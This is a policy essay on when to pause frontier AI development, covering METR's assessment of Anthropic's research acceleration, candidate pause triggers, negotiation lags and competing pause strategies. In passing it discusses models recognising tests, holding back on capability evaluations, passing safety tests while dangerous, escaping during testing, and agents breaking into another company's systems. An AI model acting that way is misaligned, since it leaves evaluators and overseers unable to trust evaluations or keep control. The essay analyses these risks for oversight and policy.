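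On the index alone, the chance that the true pace exceeded 2 was therefore about even. METR had more evidence than the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Both a company and anyone worried about a race could reasonably want to prevent that, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on whether the threshold had been crossed.

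That trust has some basis. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it published facts that reflect poorly on the process, such as Anthropic's decision to drop a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access.

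METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day, 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had by then told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published test results for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible, because the second was based on Anthropic's overall pace and the models it expected to build.

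| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Anthropic has models that had plausibly crossed the threshold | 0 |
| 12 August | METR starts its assessment | 28 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report | 30 |
| 29 October | METR finishes its assessment | 106 |
| 5 November | METR publishes | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold | 118 |

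If the July models did cross the threshold, the public learned of it 113 days later from METR and 118 days later from Anthropic. The delay would be longer if the crossing came before 15 July, and shorter if METR's suspicion about the July models was wrong. Most of the delay was not spent on writing or publishing, since METR published a week after it finished and Anthropic already had the decisive figures in August. If the public report had used the private wording, outsiders would have been warned 88 days before the November statement.

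Those 118 days would add almost four months to the decision lag for a pause. If the median forecast is 24 months away, an interim deal that takes twelve months would then need a forecast no wider than about 16 months, instead of 24. The delay would matter even more late in takeoff. On Gan's 18-month path, a trigger halfway up the scale leaves 2.9 months before top-expert-dominating AI, which would therefore arrive about a month before anyone announced that the trigger had gone off.

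Outsiders could hardly have spotted the acceleration. Mowshowitz explains that someone with only the released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. Specialists who follow the companies closely were also surprised. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

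Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) finds the central result significant but stresses that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR itself reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

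### Asking the staff

The speed-up of individual researchers should appear before that of the whole company, and be larger. Cotra supposes that half of all progress comes from growth in computing power and half from better methods. To double the overall pace without buying chips any faster, a company must then improve its methods three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods, that takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up, so Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold.

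Researcher speed-up would then be a sensitive measure of the company's pace. In this simple version, a reading of nine that was 30% too high would overstate the pace by only about 10%. The speed-up would also have risen to four before the pace reached 1.5, which is well below Anthropic's threshold.

The speed-up from AI is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as fast. A staff survey, which the AI Futures Project used in its August forecast, put the figure at four times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculates that it was more than two times in the spring. Speed-ups of two, four and twelve times imply that the company as a whole is progressing 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2 times as fast. The estimates differ in date and definition, but a government couldn't tell from them whether it was facing a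 modest improvement or a crisis.

METR (2026) warned, when it presented its own May survey, that survey respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. It had found that Anthropic's February survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly worded. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small sample.

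Kwa's estimate uses a more objective measure, the amount of code merged at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time coding, instant coding alone would only have doubled their output, as in the ten-week project. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that AI has also changed how they do the rest of their work. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. A reader of Kwa's post also reported that people at their company could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

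Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude leads, which could rise well before the overall pace does. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. This measure is closer than the others to what the forecasters mean by a Superhuman AI Researcher. But outsiders can't inspect the work, and deciding who "led" a project takes considerable judgement.

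### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

A benchmark is most informative when models get about half of it right. Suppose a model's ability rises in equal steps on the scale of METR's curve. Its score might go from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, 95% and 98%. The first step adds 23 points and the last adds three, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. Flawed questions make this worse because they can lower the highest achievable score below 100%.

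By August 2026, the best of the tests Anthropic used to show that its models couldn't automate research had saturated, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less sure of its "low" rating for that risk. Although low scores had been good evidence that a model was safe, a perfect score is only weak evidence that it is dangerous, since a model can finish every short task and still be unable to run a research programme. A pause triggered by those tests would probably have come too early, and once they had saturated they could give no further warning. METR reports that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated too. If so, the index may understate the acceleration.

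The August report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Better questions won't fix this. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, evaluators learn little about how it behaves otherwise.

A model's awareness of testing weakens triggers based on capability less than triggers based on behaviour. A model can't fake a skill it lacks, so a high score is still good evidence as long as the model hasn't seen the answers or found a way to cheat. A low score is weaker evidence, because the model could have held back. Awareness of testing would therefore cause missed warnings rather than false alarms. Missed warnings are the worse mistake for anyone who thinks being late is nine times as bad as being early.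 Measuring a company's research pace avoids part of this problem, because a model could hide its ability there only by doing worse at its daily work, which the company has strong reason to notice.

### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger removes two of the six steps between a warning and a halt, interpreting the evidence and deciding what to do. Anthropic spent its 88 days on these two steps. Someone who has to announce bad news can nearly always find a reason to collect more data first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its researchers were genuinely uncertain. It's hard to say how much the planned sale and the uncertainty each contributed to the cautious wording in August, but a rule fixed in advance would have made their influence less important.

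The usual objection to thresholds is that people dispute them just as AI reaches them. Anthropic's threshold was numerical, yet by 10 November there were still several defensible answers about whether AI had reached it. The index was 1.9, below the threshold of 2, and 1.4 with all developers included. METR called it plausible that models had crossed the threshold in July, Cotra thought it had been crossed, and Anthropic said its newest model hadn't met it but the models it expected to develop would. Little depended on the answer, because Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause alone. If an index of 2.0 had triggered a worldwide halt, companies would have had much more reason to dispute the measurement.

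Much of the dispute comes from not specifying who has the burden of proof. Suppose the written threshold is a pace of 2, and the 95% interval is as wide as METR's. If the company must show that its pace is below 2 to avoid a pause, the pause would start when the measured pace reached about 1.5. If an accuser must show that the pace is above 2, the pause would start at about 2.7.

The choice between the lenient and strict rules could change the warning time by months. If Gan's 18-month path starts from the old pace, research reaches 1.5 times its initial speed in month nine and 2.7 times in month 14, not counting the effect of extra chips. The lenient rule then leaves less than four months before top-expert-dominating AI, while the strict one leaves more than nine. The strict rule would also cause more false alarms, since a few good ideas could bring a company to 1.5 for a while before it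 slowed down.

METR's assessment would have triggered the strict rule but not the lenient one. The strict rule might even have been triggered in August, when Anthropic privately thought it plausible that its pace exceeded 2 and so could hardly have proved that it didn't.

The parties would also have to fix the method beforehand, since the choice of analysis alone moved METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. They would need to agree on which models count, which benchmarks go into the index and which years serve as the baseline. Even with a fixed method, companies could stop reporting the scores that bring them closer to the trigger, or train their models for other skills. The benchmarks will also saturate, and whoever replaces them could shift the threshold slightly. A committee that could change the method but not the trigger value might handle these problems, provided that the trigger stayed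 in force while the committee deliberated.

### Which indicators could start a pause

| Indicator | How early it moves | Precision | Time until public | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Early, if the test has long enough tasks | About nine months of progress for Mythos Preview | Weeks after release; no new readings from May to October 2026 | Yes, for models it can run |
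| Research pace from an index that includes unreleased models | Late; METR's estimate used a year of faster progress | 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace | 113 days for the July models | Only through an evaluator inside the company |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Early | Very low | Days, if the company chooses | No |
| Amount of code | Early | Exact count, unclear meaning | After each quarter | No |
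| Single benchmarks | Early, until they saturate | Good in the middle of the scale | Days after release | Yes, for models it can run |
| Training computation | Before the model exists | High if inspectors can see the chips | Often never | Yes, with inspection |

Staff surveys and code counts are too easy to dispute to justify stopping an industry, but they could justify small steps such as opening talks or sending in evaluators. Training computation is the easiest indicator for a rival government to verify, and it is available earliest. But it becomes a weaker guide to capability each year as methods improve, and it does not show whether a company is speeding up its research with the models it already has.

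The research pace measures the danger most directly. It could start a pause among companies if an outside evaluator worked permanently inside each of them, used a method fixed in advance and could publish the result without the company's consent. Such an evaluator wouldn't need eleven weeks for each reading. Two or three seems possible, since METR needed one week to publish after it had finished. The pace is still a late signal, so the trigger would have to be well below 2 to leave time for any response slower than a joint halt by companies that had already agreed on terms.

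The time horizon is the better candidate for use between governments, because each side could run the test on the other's released models and compare results. METR or someone else would first have to add tasks that take people weeks, and inspectors would have to run the test on unreleased models too. So far the test has covered American AI far more than Chinese. None of the open-weight systems in Costa's audit had a METR time horizon, and many Chinese companies release systems of that kind.

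## Whether to pause now, pause on a trigger or wait for better evidence

A pause that governments chose today would take effect only after they had negotiated it. If the United States and China opened talks this week and took about as long as past negotiators, an interim deal would start between February and December 2027, and a treaty between August 2028 and the end of 2031. People who say "pause now" are mostly asking governments to start work on a pause now. Someone who wants a treaty to stop development only at human-level AI might need that work to start just as soon. The two sides would still disagree about how long stopping takes, how much warning anyone will get, and whether it would be worse to pause too early or too late.

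### Pausing as soon as possible

In *Stop AI Now* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff. Nobody knows where the cliff is, and the train keeps moving for a while after the driver brakes. For a last-minute stop to work, someone has to know where the edge is, the driver has to brake before it, and nobody can have cut the brakes by then. Krueger isn't optimistic about any of the three. Even if each had an independent 70% chance of going right, all three would do so only 34% of the time.

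Other advocates of an early pause think a first pause would make a second one easier, because officials would have built the necessary systems and the public would have seen them work. People who would wait often treat the willingness to pause as limited and want to save it for when it matters. The advocates also doubt that anyone will know when models have become dangerous. They think that by the time everybody agreed the newest models were dangerous, it would be very late to start a process that takes months or years.

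The advocates' claim about a second pause is their least certain. Sceptics cite the COVID-19 lockdowns, which many people now judge harshly and governments might struggle to repeat. The advocates reply that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas few people would notice if companies stopped training stronger models. That seems right about the public, though investors would notice immediately.

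As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger comes so soon that only a pause launched now could prevent it. In the other 90% of cases, governments could still pause later, but an early pause that seemed pointless might make the later one less likely to succeed. Counting only catastrophes, pausing now is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of a successful later pause by more than 11 percentage points. If the chance of early danger is only 2%, a drop of just over two points is enough to make pausing now a mistake.

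Waiting could also make it harder to stop. An AI as capable as a human researcher would be worth so much money that companies would lobby much harder to keep going. It would speed up both safety and capabilities work, but probably capabilities more, because progress there is easier to measure. A secret project that now needs a team of specialists might need only one person with a good model. But if AI takes many people's jobs, voters may demand a halt they wouldn't support today.

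Scher and colleagues also argue that governments shouldn't wait. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop a dangerous capability, so they want conservative limits. They expect a halt to be harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists or chips have spread, and they worry that governments will build large secret facilities, which probably don't exist yet. These enforcement problems would be reasons to hurry even if forecasts were perfect.

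PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell the rule that, when a deadline is uncertain, people should do what would be best if it were the shortest one possible. In the newsvendor calculation, this means treating being late as infinitely worse than being early. Taken literally, the rule is a reason not to pursue a treaty. If the shortest possible deadline is nine months, no treaty will meet it, and governments should put everything into an interim deal or a halt by the companies. But PauseAI wants a treaty and accepts that getting one could take many years.

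In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world, but said he couldn't rule it out within nine months. He wants governments to hedge against early AI while also building treaties and institutions that may need many years. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues more formally for prioritising work on risks that might come early, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will work on the later risks anyway. His argument supports early preparation better than an early halt, because researchers can divide their hours between early and late risks, but a company can't easily partly pause.

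An early pause might deprive customers of less value than it seems to. Gan models a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path some months late. Computing power quadruples each year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can match its original capability research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value of their AI services for two years, but only 13% over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers starts with seven and a half months of safety research, and they lose about 4% of the value over five years. These results assume that lessons from weaker models will still help protect people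 from stronger ones, which many supporters of a later pause doubt.

### Pausing on a trigger

A conditional pause lets companies continue until a model reaches an agreed level of danger, then stops them until they can show they have it under control. One proposal from 2023 would have stopped a company once its model passed ten or more tests of the skills it would need to copy itself and survive without human help. Supporters say people who would oppose a general halt might still agree not to build something dangerous, and that nobody has to give up work they are already doing. They also expect clearer evidence of danger to make a longer pause possible.

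Their other main argument is that safety researchers learn more from stronger models. *AI risk timelines: 10% chance by year X should be the headline* argues that people should plan around the date by which the chance of danger reaches 10%, rather than 50%. One reader replied that a pause should wait until AI has sped up safety research, perhaps tenfold. At that rate, a six-month pause would produce as much research as five years at today's pace. A two-year pause that was certain to happen now would produce only two years' worth, so waiting would produce more research on average if the later pause had more than a 40% chance of happening in time. The chance of meeting all three of Krueger's conditions is 34% if each has a 70% chance and 42% if each has a 75% chance, so a small disagreement about how reliably people can stop is enough to reverse the choice.

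That calculation assumes the tenfold speed-up will happen. The reader was told that AI might become able to cause a catastrophe before it can automate safety research. Scher and colleagues add that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. Researchers would also need to trust the systems, or at least control them well enough to get honest work from them.

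A trigger doesn't need a forecast of the date, but it has to go off before the danger by at least the length of the decision lag. On Gan's 18-month path, a trigger halfway up the scale leaves only three months. A sudden discovery could eliminate even a much longer warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

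The low trigger usually suggested, such as the first crude attempts at deception, would probably have been met already, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems this summer. In that case, the conditional pause would be an immediate one. Supporters of a trigger who still want to wait have to choose a higher one and accept a shorter warning.

Officials have good reason to fear false alarms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again. Even an unheeded call for a pause can discredit the people who made it if no catastrophe follows. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand should reduce this political risk, because officials can say they followed a rule that both sides had accepted. A halt that rested on one official's judgement would be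 harder to defend.

### Moving fast and pausing near the end

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If only their life expectancy counts, launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

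Waiting can be better than either, because safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe from launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. The best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)),

or zero if the result is negative. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, r is 0.105 and the best delay is eight months. At a 20% risk, another month's wait pays only if the month's research lowers the risk by more than about 0.16 percentage points. Otherwise, ordinary deaths during the month cost more than the research saves.

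This calculation is person-affecting, meaning that it counts benefits only to people who already exist. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs the risk of launching against other threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear and biological weapons, which superintelligence might help to prevent. If only survival matters and those other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the hurdle for waiting another month falls to about 0.007 percentage points. The table compares the two views when the initial risk is 20%.

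| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay if only existing people count | Risk at launch | Best delay if only humanity's survival counts | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 19% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 7.1 years | 0.14% |

If safety progress is slow, changing the premise increases the figure from eight months to 29 years. That longer figure would fall to about eight years if the other threats had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year.

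Concern for humanity's survival doesn't always favour delay. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) finds that faster technological progress can lower the total risk, because the world passes through each dangerous stage more quickly and richer societies spend more on safety. But this result concerns progress across all sectors, whereas a pause on frontier AI would slow one technology while medicine and safety research continued.

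Bostrom doesn't fully endorse the person-affecting premise. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he called it a possible part of a more complex view. Critics objected that living people also want humanity to continue, and that AI could do worse things to people than kill them. Bostrom replied that governments do much more for living citizens than for future ones. That is true of most budgets, but a government can spend little on the distant future and still care a great deal about extinction. According to the paper's introduction, he set aside the analysis from the standpoint of humanity's survival, and it may never get done.

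His case for a late pause doesn't depend entirely on that premise. He expects researchers to learn fastest when they first have the finished system to study. In his model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slows to roughly its earlier pace and eventually to much less. The best pause in the model therefore often starts when human-level AI exists and lasts from a few months to a few years.

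This plan needs hardly any forecasting if people can recognise the system when they have built it, but they would then have to stop almost immediately. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause alone and use up its lead, since that takes no treaty. He also says that it's unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. That would cover the first burst of safety research but not the productive year after it. For a longer pause, competitors would have to stop too, and they would need an agreement ready by the time the system is built.

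In Bostrom's main model, all the AI risk comes at deployment, but a finished system could escape during testing, or someone could steal it. If that risk is large, the months before deployment, when researchers learn most, are also dangerous, and the pause should come before the system exists.

Safety tests would help, although a dangerous system could pass them. In another version of Bostrom's model, a system fails a test with the same probability that it would cause a catastrophe. A system with a 50% risk passes half the time. If researchers then cut the risk to 40%, it passes the next test 60% of the time. So 30% of such systems pass both tests, and an impatient company might treat two passes as enough reason to launch.

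### Preparing without pausing

Governments could also build the means to stop AI development and decide later whether to use them. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that people who accept that humanity might have to slow AI down to survive, but oppose making that possible, are in effect planning to die in those cases. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), which favors a long pause, similarly argued that if the world can't stop AI development today, it should at least hurry to build the means to stop it later.

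Preparation helps most by shortening the lag. If earlier talks had settled most of a treaty's text, finishing it might take four months instead of 20 or more. With that lag, governments with the wide forecast in the worked example could launch the pause in 4.6 months.

But they would have to finish preparing by then. A year of preparation would be too slow under that forecast, so governments would have to negotiate the halt and build the means to carry it out at the same time. If the forecast were only 10 months wide, the launch could wait 15 months, which would leave time for a year of preparation. Preparing first and deciding later therefore works better for someone with a precise or distant forecast than for someone who is simply unsure.

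Preparation could also change what rivals want to do. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both hold back. Suppose that country values a surviving world it leads at 1, a shared one at 0.75 and one its rival leads at 0.5. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 on average and holding back is worth 0.675. If the rival rushes, the country does better by rushing too. Each would stop if it were sure the other had stopped, and inspections could give it that assurance.

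This result does not hold for all values. If the country values a shared world at only 0.5, holding back is worth 0.45 and the country would rather rush, as in Gan's game. Inspectors would then have to deter cheating as well as reassure each side.

Carlsmith sees several dangers in the mechanisms for stopping AI development. An international body that can stop it everywhere would hold a lot of power, and a badly designed system could give authoritarian governments an advantage or provoke a backlash. Preparation can also replace action, if a government announces registers, auditors and talks for years without making any company stop.

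### Which assumption matters most

| Position | Decision lag it assumes | Forecast it needs | Relative costs it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause as soon as possible | Months to years, and growing | None | Being late is far worse than being early |
| Pause on a trigger | Weeks to months | No date, but an indicator that moves at least one lag ahead | Being late is worse, but false alarms are expensive |
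| Move fast, then pause briefly | Days to weeks | Very little, if people recognise the critical system | Every year of delay costs many lives |
| Prepare without pausing | Long now, short later | Precise enough to show that there is time to prepare | Halting is expensive and preparing is cheap |

The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time and keeps the rest, using the worked example's 31-month-wide forecast.

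| How bad a month late is compared with a month early | Launch date with a one-month lag | Launch date with an 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 23 months from now | 6 months from now |
| 9 times as bad | 8 months from now | 9 months ago |
| 99 times as bad | 5 months ago | 22 months ago |

Changing the lag moves the launch by 17 months. Treating one mistake as 99 times as bad as the other, rather than equally bad, moves it by 28 months. With such a wide forecast, people disagree about when to start mainly because they fear different mistakes, and two people who agreed on how long a treaty takes could still want to start more than two years apart. If the forecast were 10 months wide, the same change in how the mistakes are weighed would move the launch by only nine months, and the lag would matter more. More precise forecasts would therefore narrow the disagreement about when to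 start, even among people who still disagreed about how bad each mistake is.

Evidence could also settle part of the dispute about the downsides of pausing early. The value of an early month of pause depends on how much safety researchers can do with it and whether what they learn carries over to stronger systems. Companies could check whether it carries over by testing, on this year's models, safety methods that researchers developed on last year's.
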